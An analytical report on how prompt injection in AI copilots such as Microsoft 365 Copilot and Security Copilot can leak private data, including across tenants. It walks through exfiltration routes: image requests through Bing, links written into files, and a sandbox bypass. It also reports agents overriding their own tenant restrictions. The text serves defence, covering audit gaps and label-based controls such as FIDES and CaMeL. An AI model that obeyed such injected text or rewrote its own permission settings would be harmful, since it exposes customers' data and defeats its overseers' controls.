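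**SearchLeak**, which Microsoft tracks as CVE-2026-42824, required the user to click a link. The link led to a real Microsoft address and carried a search phrase, which Copilot treated as an instruction. The attacker's text therefore arrived as though the user had typed it, unlike text hidden in a log, so the case is weak evidence about whether models can tell data from instructions. It is more useful as evidence about how output is handled. Microsoft had a step that made any image in an answer harmless, but Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) found that the step ran only once the answer was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already sent the request for the image.

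Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, says the victim would see Copilot "thinking" for a moment and then perhaps an odd-looking response. Even email subject lines were worth stealing, because they often contain one-time security codes that can let an attacker into other accounts.

Microsoft fixed the flaw before Varonis published, and SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* notes that users didn't have to do anything. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reported no public evidence at the time that attackers had exploited it.

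SearchLeak raised the same scoring question as GrafanaGhost, which is whether to treat the need for an ordinary click as a safeguard. Microsoft rated the flaw critical under its own system but gave it only 6.5 out of 10 on the industry's shared scale because the victim has to act, The Next Web reports. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, having judged that no user action was needed, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026). The difference matters because companies use such scores to help decide what to repair first.

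**ReLeak** came from the same team as EchoLeak. The team became Cato AI Labs after Cato bought Aim Security in September 2025, and it used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. Its report of 3 December 2026 describes three ways to get data out of Copilot, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* summarises them. Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement, according to a passage from the report in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. Shah saw the same pattern with GPT-4o.

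In the first route, Bing fetched the image, much as in SearchLeak. (TechRadar names Teams, but the other accounts name Bing.) In the second, Copilot wrote a link containing private data into a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file and saved it to the company's storage. A background service then followed the link while processing the file. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that this could happen after the chat had ended, so a user who closed the session because something looked wrong might have been too late to stop it.

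The third route used Copilot's ability to run short programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, these programs ran in an isolated environment with no outgoing network traffic, but Cato bypassed the restriction and sent data directly to an outside server.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. The last flaw to be patched therefore stayed open for 87 to 109 days after Cato reported it. Cato knew of no affected customers.

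Cato's researchers complained that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, so they have an incentive to say this, but the details support them. Microsoft had added a defense against each known attack route, but the researchers kept finding ways around these defenses because the assistant still followed instructions in untrusted text.

The absence of known victims is moderately reassuring, because much of the stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's own services, and Microsoft was presumably well placed to look for earlier attacks. Its customers were much less able to do so, partly because the audit records they can see have gaps.

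### From an outside server to a customer's ticket

Most of the log experiments measured false verdicts and bad commands, so these cases supply some of the missing evidence on data leaks. Here, commercial assistants read an attacker's text, picked out private information and put it where the attacker could get it. EchoLeak's email requested the most sensitive item in the context window and left the model to choose it. If one of A's alerts were in the window during a session for B, a similar request could presumably lead the model to pick it out.

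Varonis and Ravia demonstrated working attacks but did not report how often the attacks succeed. The flaws these attacks used no longer exist, and none of them was in Security Copilot.

All four attacks took data that the victim was entitled to see and sent it out of her organisation. None of them moved data between tenants either. Data has crossed between customers in other products, but through ordinary software faults. Asana's tool server had one. Grafana Labs once had a bug, unrelated to AI, that could write parts of one customer's metrics into another's error log, where the normal interface displayed them. A leak from one customer to another through a copilot would combine an injection with access to both customers' data, and nobody appears to have demonstrated that combination.

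The intruder at B would find some of this easier than the researchers did, because he already reads B's tickets and doesn't need to send the data to an outside server. Beyond getting the model to obey, much of the researchers' work went into getting the data out. Two of the three weaknesses behind SearchLeak concerned only the image and how it reached the attacker's server, and Ravia's team had to get past the removal of external links and then a list of permitted websites.

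In the ticket attack, the analyst may notice the leak because she reads the leaked sentence before she pastes it. If it says that another of the provider's customers saw the domain in March, she may well decide not to paste it. The image attacks avoided this obstacle by putting the private data inside a web address that few users would inspect.

The analyst is less likely to question the sentence if it includes only the facts that the domain has been active since March and belongs to a known intruder, because she asked for exactly that information and it could have come from a vendor's feed. She could check the references, but EchoLeak showed that injected text can remove a reference. If the provider lets the copilot write to tickets directly, B's staff may read the sentence before she does.

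### Why blocking web requests is not enough

The usual advice after these findings is to control where an assistant's output can send data. Varonis recommends making output safe when the browser displays it and reviewing the list of websites a page may load images from. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security firm Acalvio, told Infosecurity Magazine that companies should block web addresses at the network level.

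A network block would have worked against GrafanaGhost, where the victim's browser contacted the attacker's server directly. It would have done much less for users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, where data could leave by two routes that only Microsoft could have closed. In SearchLeak, the browser contacted Bing, which Microsoft's page allowed, and Bing's server then contacted the attacker's. The request passing through the company's firewall would have been to a search engine. In ReLeak's second route, a Microsoft service made the request from Microsoft's infrastructure, so a firewall at the company's offices would have had nothing to block.

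A vendor could go further and stop its assistant from causing any outside request. This would be worth doing for a security copilot, because most attackers have no account at B and would need an outside server to collect what they stole. The intruder in the example doesn't need an outside server, because the provider's software saves the ticket in the provider's ticket system and B's employee account opens it through the normal page. All the traffic is between systems that are supposed to exchange it.

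A stricter list of destinations could not solve the problem either. A log line from B's workstation belongs in B's ticket, because B is in V(x) for that line, but a domain from A's private report does not. A filter that checks only the destination must allow both or refuse both, and if it refused both, the provider could not tell B about its own incident.

Content filters have a related difficulty. They can look for material that seldom belongs in an outgoing message, such as a long list of card numbers. But tickets about break-ins contain many domains, addresses and file hashes, and one of A's domains looks no different from one of B's. The text doesn't show which customer's record a domain came from or who has permission to see it, so a check on the ticket would need that information from elsewhere to catch a leaked domain.

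## Why the leak can stay hidden until an audit

In the case of bank A and company B, an alarm goes off before anything leaks. The analyst opens the copilot because of an alert about a workstation at B. She may well remove the intruder the same day, but she can still paste a line of A's report into B's ticket without anyone noticing.

### Silent failures and undetected attacks

A silent failure produces no error, no alarm and no output that its reader would recognise as wrong, so more people watching the same screens would not find it. Many other undetected attacks leave traces that somebody could have acted on, but no detection rule covers them or the alert sits in a queue until the shift ends. A better rule or another analyst would help in those cases.

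The difference has an exact form. Let h be everything that happened and v(i, h) the part of it that party i can see. A leak is silent for i if some ordinary history h′, without a leak, would have looked the same:

v(i, h′) = v(i, h).

A, for instance, may see its provider's analyst search its workspace, but she also does this on days when nothing leaks. A leak can go unnoticed by each party alone and still become obvious once someone compares A's report with B's ticket, which contains a line from it.

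Cloud engineers have a related problem. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud that users noticed while the monitoring software still rated the system healthy. In some incidents, virtual machines had severe network trouble but the monitor kept receiving their heartbeats, the regular signals that a machine is running. In these cases, nobody repaired anything until a user reported the problem.

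The model has four cases, depending on whether the user and the monitor each see a problem. If neither does, the model counts no failure. That makes sense for a slow network, where a fault nobody notices does little harm. But in a cross-tenant leak the harm falls on tenant A, which isn't using the session, so the model would count the leak as normal service.

### Why nobody notices

Every query in the leak is authorised, whereas data-access monitoring tends to look for failed logins, refused requests and accounts active where they shouldn't be. The copilot searches A's workspace with the analyst's valid rights, which she may use many times a week for A's own benefit.

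A software fault can look just as normal. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one wrong filter and returned the count for the unfiltered data, with the standard success code and no warning. The worst count was 691 times too large.

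If a shared intelligence index treated a misnamed tenant filter this way, a search meant for B's records would cover every customer's, and the log would show a successful search. Dip and colleagues point out that checking the response alone can't reveal such a fault, because the response is well formed and internally consistent. Detecting the fault takes extra queries. None of the 15 APIs was a security product, so the proportion may be quite different for SOC tools.

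Ordinary software tests can miss security failures too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security-focused tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, about 17%. It mainly shows that an agent's work can pass its unit tests and still break a security requirement. A test that checks only whether the copilot found the right domain would pass even if the copilot also leaked another tenant's intelligence.

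A leak can stay hidden because the copilot's answer reads well. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu runs himself. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In one, error messages got into the text that a model was summarising, and the model turned them into a confident report of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". A person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures, often because something seemed odd, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. The figures come from a single system, and Wu selected failures that its automated checks had missed.

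Reading the output would probably catch fewer leaks than that, because a leaked sentence can be true, relevant and well written. SOC staff mostly check a model's output for accuracy. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), and several described a colleague's review as their safeguard. A colleague who checks the copilot's statement about the domain will confirm that the domain is malicious and be more confident about sending the answer to B.

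Even that check may not last. Practitioners in almost every interview gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, and a few admitted that they don't always verify a model's output. One SOC manager described how people skip a review because the tool has worked so far, and then keep skipping it. Engineers in the study worried about leaks between customer environments, but one insisted that mixing customers' data should not even be possible, and someone who believes that has little reason to look for a leak in an answer.

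A second model reviewing the first would have a similar weakness. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that language models acting as judges took an agent's confident closing message as evidence of success. That study was about unfinished tasks, but a judge that reads only the answer has no better way to tell whose data is in it.

**An indicator does not show which tenant it came from.** B's logs probably contain some of the domains in A's report, so finding one of them in B's ticket does not prove a leak. An investigator needs a detail that B could not have supplied, such as a domain that no machine at B has contacted or a sighting from before the break-in at B. Even then, she has to rule out every feed and public article the copilot could have used. She could skip much of this work if an ownership label had stayed with the text.

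**The recipient has no reason to complain.** The users Huang and colleagues describe reported faults because the faults hurt them, but B's staff get a quicker diagnosis than they expected. If they wonder how the provider knew so much, they will probably credit its experience. The intruder is the reader most likely to recognise the line's value, and he will keep quiet. The fault in Asana's tool server apparently lasted about five weeks before Asana found it.

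**The owner cannot see the recipient's session.** A can see its own workspace but not B's ticket or the provider's console. The table shows what each party would see in the example and why it would seem normal.

| Party | What it sees | The ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | The provider's analyst searched A's workspace | She is looking after A's security |
| The analyst | An answer linking the domain to a known intruder | The copilot found it in a vendor's feed |
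| Company B | A useful ticket | The provider is good at its job |
| Someone reading the provider's audit log | A prompt at a certain time | An analyst was on shift |

Only the provider has access to all of these. It could combine them, but it would need a reason to, and if it found a leak, it would have to discuss it with a bank, which would be awkward.

### What the audit log contains

An audit log should help someone reconstruct what happened. Microsoft divides Security Copilot's records into three kinds. Admin events cover changes to settings, plugins and agents. Activity metadata shows, for example, that a user entered a prompt at a specific time, along with the type of activity. Both go into the unified audit log in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. The third kind, the text of prompts and responses, is available only through a separate Purview tool, Data Security Posture Management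 for AI (DSPM for AI).

The audit log might therefore show that the analyst entered a prompt at 10:14 on the day of the leak. It would show the same entry if she had asked the copilot to correct her spelling.

None of this is available unless a security administrator has let Purview store Security Copilot's data, either during initial setup or later in the owner settings. To keep the text as well, the organisation has to set up DSPM for AI and configure a policy that captures Copilot interactions. *Microsoft Purview Powering Data Security and Compliance for Security Copilot* (Blundo, 2025) lists that policy among the things an administrator must turn on. Capturing the text also requires a Microsoft 365 E5 licence, according to Microsoft. Many customers will have one, since Security Copilot now comes with E5, but they still have to configure the policy.

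Microsoft 365 Copilot is easier to audit in this respect. An organisation that already has auditing on needs no further set-up, and according to Microsoft's training material, the logs include the resources Copilot used to produce a response. An administrator who knows that product could easily assume Security Copilot works the same way.

With Azure Lighthouse, the analyst works in the provider's portal, so the record of her prompt is presumably in the provider's Purview, not in A's or B's. If so, neither customer could look it up without the provider's help.

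Audit records can also have gaps that their readers don't know about. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* reports that a flaw left Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit records incomplete, and that Microsoft fixed it on 17 August 2025 without notifying customers.

Wu had a similar experience with diagnostic tools. His longest failure, a backup that didn't work for 60 days, lasted partly because the operating system was blocking the tools he used to investigate it. They returned empty results, which his software recorded as normal. An auditor who finds no Security Copilot activity in a log has the same problem. She can't conclude anything from this until she establishes that logging was on and that she had permission to see the results.

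### A leak on 10 January 2026

Suppose the analyst pastes the leaked line into B's ticket on 10 January 2026, and an auditor starts work in December. Microsoft keeps service logs containing session data for up to 90 days and unified audit log records for 180 days by default.

| Date | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| 10 January | The session, the ticket and the service logs all exist, as does the audit metadata if logging is on |
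| 10 April | The service logs have reached their 90-day limit |
| 9 July | The audit metadata has reached its 180-day default |
| December | The auditor finds neither, unless someone extended retention |

The dates here are fairly typical of an annual audit. If a leak is equally likely on any day and the auditor examines the logs once every T days, then the chance that a record with a retention period of L days still exists when she looks is

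P = L / T, for L ≤ T.

With a yearly audit, the chance that a record still exists when the audit takes place is 180/365, or about 49%, for the audit metadata and at most 90/365, or about 25%, for the service logs. An audit every six months would raise the chance for the metadata to nearly 99%, but the metadata shows only that somebody entered a prompt.

An organisation can extend the retention of its audit log, but only before the records expire. E5 customers get a year's retention by default for some Microsoft services. *Control 3.1*, part of an unofficial guide to these settings, warns that this default does not cover Copilot interactions, which are kept for 180 days unless someone creates a custom policy. According to *Control 1.7 — Portal Walkthrough*, from the same guide, a custom policy has no effect beyond 180 days if the user lacks the right licence, and the system gives no warning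 of this. In that case, the administrator would see a one-year policy and discover the limit only when she needed the records.

Captured text has its own retention rules, which changed during 2026. In March, Microsoft began letting administrators set a separate policy for Copilot interactions, which they can also use to delete the text sooner, according to its *Separate Retention policies for Copilots and AI Apps* (2026). Coverage was inconsistent until 17 June, when retention policies were extended to all supported Copilot apps, according to itelio's *Retention support expanded to all supported Microsoft Copilot apps*. A provider that configured retention in January should therefore check whether its policy applied to Security Copilot at the time. Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses* warns organisations to set these policies before they start using the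 AI, or risk losing data that an investigation may need.

The session could outlast both kinds of log because it has no fixed expiry date. If the analyst never deleted it, the leaked answer may still be under her account in December, among a year's worth of other answers.

If she did delete the session, the evidence would disappear in stages. If she deleted it on 1 February, say, Microsoft would mark the data as deleted, and after 30 days, on 3 March, queries could no longer reach it. A background process would then erase it, and the backups would expire after another four days. Deleting a session doesn't affect the service logs, so they could still contain the answer until 10 April, but they belong to Microsoft, and the provider would presumably have to ask for them while they existed.

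B's ticket is the most durable evidence. It contains the sentence, the date and the analyst's name, and the provider probably keeps its tickets for years. Reports to customers may last as long. But an auditor who has the ticket and no session can't tell whether the analyst got the sentence from the copilot, a colleague or memory.

### Which audits could find it

Several kinds of audit could come across the leak, and each examines a different part of it.

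**A review of A's logs** would show that the provider accessed A's workspace. If the logs include the text of queries, A's reviewer might reasonably ask why the analyst searched for the intruder's domain on a day when she had no open incident at A. But providers routinely search for known intruders, so the reviewer is likely to accept that explanation. By December, A's own records of the search may also have expired.

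**A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) examination** is an independent auditor's assessment of a company's controls against set criteria. Microsoft's FAQ lists SOC 2 compliance for Security Copilot, covering security, availability and confidentiality, but this applies to Microsoft's service and not to how a provider's analysts use it. An examiner assessing the provider might check whether staff have only the access they need and whether managers review that access. The provider could pass both checks, because the analyst needs her access to A and B. The examiner might find the leak if the provider had a control meant to keep one customer's data out of another's tickets and the examiner tested it on a ticket containing leaked data.

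**A check on licence or sharing terms** is the most promising of these audits because it starts from the information and follows it to its recipients. A could give the provider the domains in its report and ask it to search every other customer's tickets. That search would work in December, since the tickets still exist. It would find a copied domain but miss a paraphrase, such as a remark that the intruder had been active since March. It would also find domains that came from B's own logs, so someone would have to investigate each match. A would also need a reason to ask for the search. A vendor that suspects a customer of passing on its feed might do so, but a bank that thinks its report is safe probably won't.

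**A penetration test** shows what an attacker could do now. Microsoft's tests of the boundaries between tenants would look for a way into A's data without permission. The analyst already has permission, so Security Copilot can pass those tests while the leak remains possible. A provider could commission a more relevant test, with harmless text planted in a test customer's logs and an analyst who has rights at two customers. If the text caused a leak, the provider would learn that such a leak is possible, but not whether one had happened on 10 January.

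Audits are better at finding problems that someone has already thought of. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents on his own system and asked whether his automated daily audit, as it stood before each one, could have caught it. The audit would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, it had no check for that type of problem. The checks he added afterwards would block at least part of the same class of failure in 13 of the 15. These were software checks on one person's system, but the same probably applies to audit checklists, and a provider may not add cross-tenant leaks to its checklist until it has found one.

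### Whether capturing the full text would be enough

An obvious remedy is for the provider to keep every copilot conversation. With DSPM for AI configured and retention set to two years, the auditor in December could read the analyst's question and the copilot's answer in full. Blundo shows how investigators can search for Security Copilot conversations, collect them for a legal case and open the details of any one of them. Once somebody suspected a leak, the provider could use these records to establish what B had received and when, and to tell A exactly which domains the intruder might know about.

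The auditor would still have to find the answer that contains the leak. If a provider's analysts get 1,000 answers a week from the copilot, that is 52,000 a year, and an auditor who reads 500 at random has about a 1% chance of reading that one. She needs software to narrow down the answers.

Purview's reports sort interactions by the type of sensitive information in them. In Blundo's example, the common types for Security Copilot include IP addresses, and she advises making sure that people use such information for legitimate purposes. People in a SOC nearly always do, so a report on answers containing IP addresses would mix A's information in with much of the provider's normal work.

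Purview also has a category for unauthorised disclosure, which accounted for some of the seven potentially unsafe Security Copilot interactions in Blundo's example. A classifier can recognise a conversation about passing on secrets, but the leak doesn't involve one, because the analyst asked about a domain and the copilot told her about it.

An experiment by Dip and colleagues suggests how much the missing information matters. A language model judged whether agents had received faulty data, and software withheld the data whenever the judge objected. When the judge saw only the ordinary responses, the agents still gave wrong answers 70.8% of the time. That fell to 6.1% when the same judge, with the same powers, also saw the results of extra queries designed to expose the fault. A reviewer who reads captured answers without knowing whose data they contain is in the same position as the judge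 when it saw only the ordinary responses.

Capturing the text also puts answers about all thirty customers in one more place, where anyone with permission to view captured prompts can read them. That alone may break the terms of a report marked TLP:RED, which A meant for a few named people. Microsoft describes the captured material as pairs of prompts and responses, so it may not include the log lines that the copilot retrieved in between. The auditor might then find the leaked sentence but not the planted text that caused it.

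The auditor would also need a record of who was allowed to see the information on the day of the leak. If tenant A published its report in September, after the leak, an auditor who checks tenant B's ticket against December's permissions will conclude that B was entitled to all of the information in it.

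## Tracking which tenant owns each piece of data

The auditor's job in December would be much easier if the copilot had recorded, for every answer, which records went into it and which tenants were allowed to see them that day. Software can use the same information to prevent leaks. Each record has an ownership label that lists its permitted tenants, and ordinary code outside the model checks whether the tenant being served is on the list. The code compares names and doesn't interpret the record's text, so an instruction planted in a log entry can't change the result.

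### Checking at retrieval and again before the answer is shown

In a session for company B, the software discards every record x whose label V(x) does not include B. It does this during retrieval, so the model never receives bank A's report.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, built a check of this kind and tested it on 300 documents belonging to three invented tenants. Without the check, 98% to 100% of searches aimed at another tenant's documents returned some of that tenant's data. They also ran 90 searches containing injected instructions, of which 62% to 80% retrieved another tenant's data without the check and none did with it. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model usually took several seconds to answer.

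Some databases can apply the tenant check only after they have ranked the results. This can make the search useless, and it also hints that other tenants have relevant material. In Arceo and Narsing's test, the search found all the relevant passages in an index of 100 but only 0.2% of them in an index of 50,000, because other tenants' passages had filled the list of results.

Their test users had no rights to each other's documents, but a provider's analyst may have rights at both A and B. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent can name the tenant in its request and the server checks only that the user has rights at that tenant. In 41 trials with a plausible pretext, the agent asked for another tenant's data 26 times, and the server supplied it every time.

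They then removed the tenant from the request, so that no tool call could specify one. In 12 of 56 trials, the agent got around this by rewriting the setting that listed its permitted tenants. The session's tenant therefore has to come from a signed credential that the agent can't alter. Baig and colleagues' design returns data from every tenant on the credential, so an analyst working for tenant B would need a credential that covers only B.

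The software checks tenant ownership again before it shows or saves the answer, because earlier turns and saved notes can bring records into the context window without a new search. A provider may also deliberately run some sessions that cover several customers.

### The rule for combining labels

An answer may go only to tenants permitted to see every record it drew on. If the answer drew on records x₁ to xₙ, its permitted readers are

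V(answer) = V(x₁) ∩ V(x₂) ∩ … ∩ V(xₙ),

and the software may put it in a place with readers R only if R is contained in V(answer). Suppose a copilot reads A's report, an incident note that A and B share, and a public article. Leaving the provider out of the sets for the moment,

{A} ∩ {A, B} ∩ {everyone} = {A}.

An answer is open only to parties who may read every source it uses. If A may read all three sources but B may read only two, only A may see the answer. The same rule covers an investigation across customers when the provider is listed as a reader. A's report is open to {A, provider} and B's logs to {B, provider}, so an answer that uses both is open only to {provider}. The provider's analyst can read it in her console, but it can't go into either customer's ticket.

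Data can leak without an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an assistant that reads an email from Priya with early sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Only Alex, the assistant's user, may then see its reply, and the software won't send it to Marco without asking.

Nobody can reliably determine which records in the context window influenced an answer, so the software has to assume they all did. It will therefore block some answers that don't leak anything. But when two customers hold private reports on the same domain, it also catches the leak that the test on single records misses, because the combined label includes the restrictions on both reports.

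### What the log has to contain

The software has to log six things for each answer so that the check works and an auditor can repeat it later. The examples in the table come from the leak into B's ticket.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Session tenant | B | Which customer the copilot was working for |
| Recipient tenants | B and the provider | Who could read the ticket |
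| Record identifiers | One of A's alerts and several of B's log entries | What the answer drew on |
| Labels at the time | {A, provider} and {B, provider} | Whether the recipients had permission that day |
| Tool call | A search of A's workspace for the domain | How A's record got in |
| Text that prompted the call | The analyst's question and the planted log entry | Whether an attacker could have steered the search |

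The last field is the hardest to fill, because no one can tell for certain which words caused the model to make a call. The software can log the question and the identifiers of everything in the context window when the call was made. Logging identifiers instead of full text keeps the log from becoming another store of A's secrets, but the provider then has to keep the records themselves for as long as it keeps the log.

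A provider whose copilot gives 1,000 answers a week, each drawing on 20 records, would add about a million entries a year, which an ordinary database can handle. An auditor could run a single query to find every answer that went to a tenant outside its combined label.

The log has to list every record the software read, including those it read indirectly. Baig and colleagues studied a commercial property-management system in which a query could combine a table of reservations with a table of customers. The tenant filter applied only to the reservations, and an early version of the audit log listed only that table. In the worst case, 15.72% of the links between two tables crossed from one tenant to another, so such a query could disclose another tenant's customers without the log recording it.

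They also warn about database connections that software keeps open and reuses. If a connection still carries the previous user's permissions, the next user can read the previous user's data through a correct query, and the audit trail won't show it. Opening a new connection for each request avoids the problem but took 638 milliseconds on their network, about 21 times as long as a typical query. They consider this an upper bound because the traffic had to cross a private network.

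### FIDES

Software that attaches labels to data and restricts where the data may go is an example of information-flow control, which is decades older than language models. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to AI agents in a system called FIDES. Every item the agent reads has one label for who may read it and another for whether its source is trusted. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks these labels against a policy. (*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes FIDES as leaving this to the language model, but the algorithm that Costa and colleagues published puts the check in the surrounding program.)

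One of their policies allows an important action only if nothing untrusted has influenced it. A SOC could rarely use this policy in its pure form, because outsiders write part of almost every log. Another policy allows a tool to send information to a destination only if everyone with access to that destination is allowed to read it. Under this policy, an intruder's injected instruction could still put nonsense into B's ticket, but it couldn't put any of A's report there.

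FIDES does not normally check the answers it gives its user. If B's staff used the copilot directly, the provider would have to extend the check to those answers, which Costa and colleagues say is possible.

Once an agent has read a restricted item, its later actions carry the same restriction. FIDES avoids this in some cases by storing the item in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The agent can then pass the variable to a tool without reading the item, or use a second model, which has no tools, to extract information from it.

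Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent without policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
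| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent, after the researchers excluded cases the benchmark misjudged. But FIDES completed only about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. A stronger model, o1, narrowed the gap. The test used variables only for untrusted data, not for data with restricted readers, so a rule about tenants might block more or less work.

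An empty search result, such as "no other customer has seen this hash," is harder to label because it draws on no record. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, a search result carries the labels of everything the search could have read. Only the provider could then see an empty result from a search of all thirty customers' data, so the copilot couldn't pass the "no" to B. Costa and colleagues accept that FIDES can still leak information when a secret affects what the agent does next, because enforcing noninterference would forbid too many ordinary actions.

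### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates the agent's plan from the data it processes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes its two models, a privileged one that writes the plan and a quarantined one that handles untrusted content. The plan is a program. For the analyst's question, it might search B's logs for the domain, extract the machine names and list them. The planted instruction arrives after the privileged model has written the program, so it can't add a search of A's workspace. It could still make the quarantined model extract the wrong names.

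The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, had to add a description of the output format to every tool. A provider could write these descriptions once for its SOC tools. Planning an investigation in advance is harder, because an analyst often can't say what to search for next until she has seen the last result, and the plan has to anticipate every branch.

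Other researchers have measured what CaMeL costs:

- *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.
- On the banking tasks alone, *The LLMbda Calculus* reports 18 successes in 48 attempts with CaMeL's policies on. Its own system, Randori, completed roughly twice as many.
- *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.
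- *AttriGuard* (2026) measured delays one to two orders of magnitude longer than without a defence.

All four papers present or favour a competing defence, so the low completion rates warrant some caution. The delay may matter more in a SOC, where an analyst with a queue of alerts will probably stop using a copilot that takes minutes to answer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* estimates that reusing known plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary parsers could cut time and tokens by up to half.

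### Products in 2026

Microsoft has begun to put FIDES into products, though not into Security Copilot as far as its announcements show. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could use FIDES in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The software records the labels and the policy decision for each call, which would fill several fields of the log. GitHub's command-line coding assistant and tool server also have experimental support for labels.

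The Agent Framework version has three confidentiality levels: public, private and user identity. A's report and B's logs would both be "private", so these levels can't separate them. A provider would need labels that list the permitted readers. Microsoft has published an experimental gateway that can attach such lists to the tools an agent calls, but someone has to write a labelling function for each tool and write or choose a policy.

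### When one record blocks the rest of the session

Because the combined label is an intersection, it can only shrink. Suppose a session for B reads one of A's alerts. From then on, the copilot can't write anything to B's ticket, even B's own log entries, because A's alert might have influenced the text. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading more data can't lift such a block.

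Their remedy is a temporary branch. The agent copies its session, reads the restricted record in the copy, and either discards the copy or brings back a small result, such as a yes or no. If A's alert turns out to be irrelevant, the agent discards the branch and can keep writing to B's ticket. If the alert is relevant, the branch helps much less, because a "yes" still depends on A's data. B may receive that answer only if A has agreed to release it.

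Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on their own benchmark of 20 corporate workflows. It completed 87% to 91% of the tasks, and no attack succeeded. Removing branches cut completion from 88% to 56.5% with one of the three models. Two FIDES configurations completed 36% to 46% of the tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks against them succeeded, but the researchers note that those configurations didn't include all of the benchmark's rules.

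Another approach is to tell the agent about the labels so that it can take them into account when planning. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does this with Prudentia, which completed more tasks and needed less human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without telling the agent about them.

Agent Framework can also ask a person to approve a blocked action. In a provider's SOC that person would be the analyst, who has no authority to release A's report because only A can add B to V(x). Keeping the report out of B's session is far simpler, so the system should rely mainly on the check at retrieval.

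### Missing and wrong labels

The intersection rule is reliable only if the labels it combines are correct. If an import process marks A's report as open to everyone, the software will apply the rule correctly and still let the report into B's ticket.

Labels should come from the system that supplied the data, never from the data's own text. B and the provider are allowed to read a log entry from B's workstation because of where it came from, whatever the intruder has written in it. Imported threat intelligence is harder to label because the label depends on markings that the sender may have left out and the importer may ignore.

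Software also needs a rule for data with no label. Agent Framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, a default that Microsoft says it may tighten. This would be dangerous for a provider, since a new unlabelled feed would be open to all thirty customers. APPA blocks an action if it needs a label that nobody can establish. A provider could get much the same protection by making unlabelled imports visible only to its own staff.

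That default would cause some irritation. An analyst who couldn't quote a public article in a ticket would ask somebody to correct the label. Nobody would complain about a label that is too permissive, so those mistakes can last for years. A provider has to look for them by regularly comparing its labels with the contracts and licences behind them. Baig and colleagues compare their list of database tables with the real database on every test run, and found three wrong settings when they introduced the comparison. One had caused the system to return deleted rows.

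None of these systems' tests used commercial threat feeds, so they give no estimate of how often such labels are wrong.

### Summaries and copied text

A model's summary of ten records is new text with no label. The software can give it the combined label of everything in the context window, and *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses this method to catch paraphrases. Its checker receives the full list of records the agent has read, so it doesn't need to find tenant A's domain in the text. But if the copilot saves the summary as a note without its label, a later session will treat the note as an ordinary record.

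Carrying labels forward creates what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion, where data picks up restrictions until every item carries all of them. A provider's summary of this month's attacks, drawn from thirty customers' incidents, would carry all thirty customers' restrictions, so none of them could read it.

More precise tracking might help. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES with its own system, NeuroTaint, which tries to detect whether information actually influenced an output. In 140 cases where none had, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised 1. In 42 cases where the information had been reworded several times, NeuroTaint caught 35 and FIDES caught 31. NeuroTaint still missed seven of those 42 leaks, which is a lot for a provider to accept in exchange for fewer interruptions.

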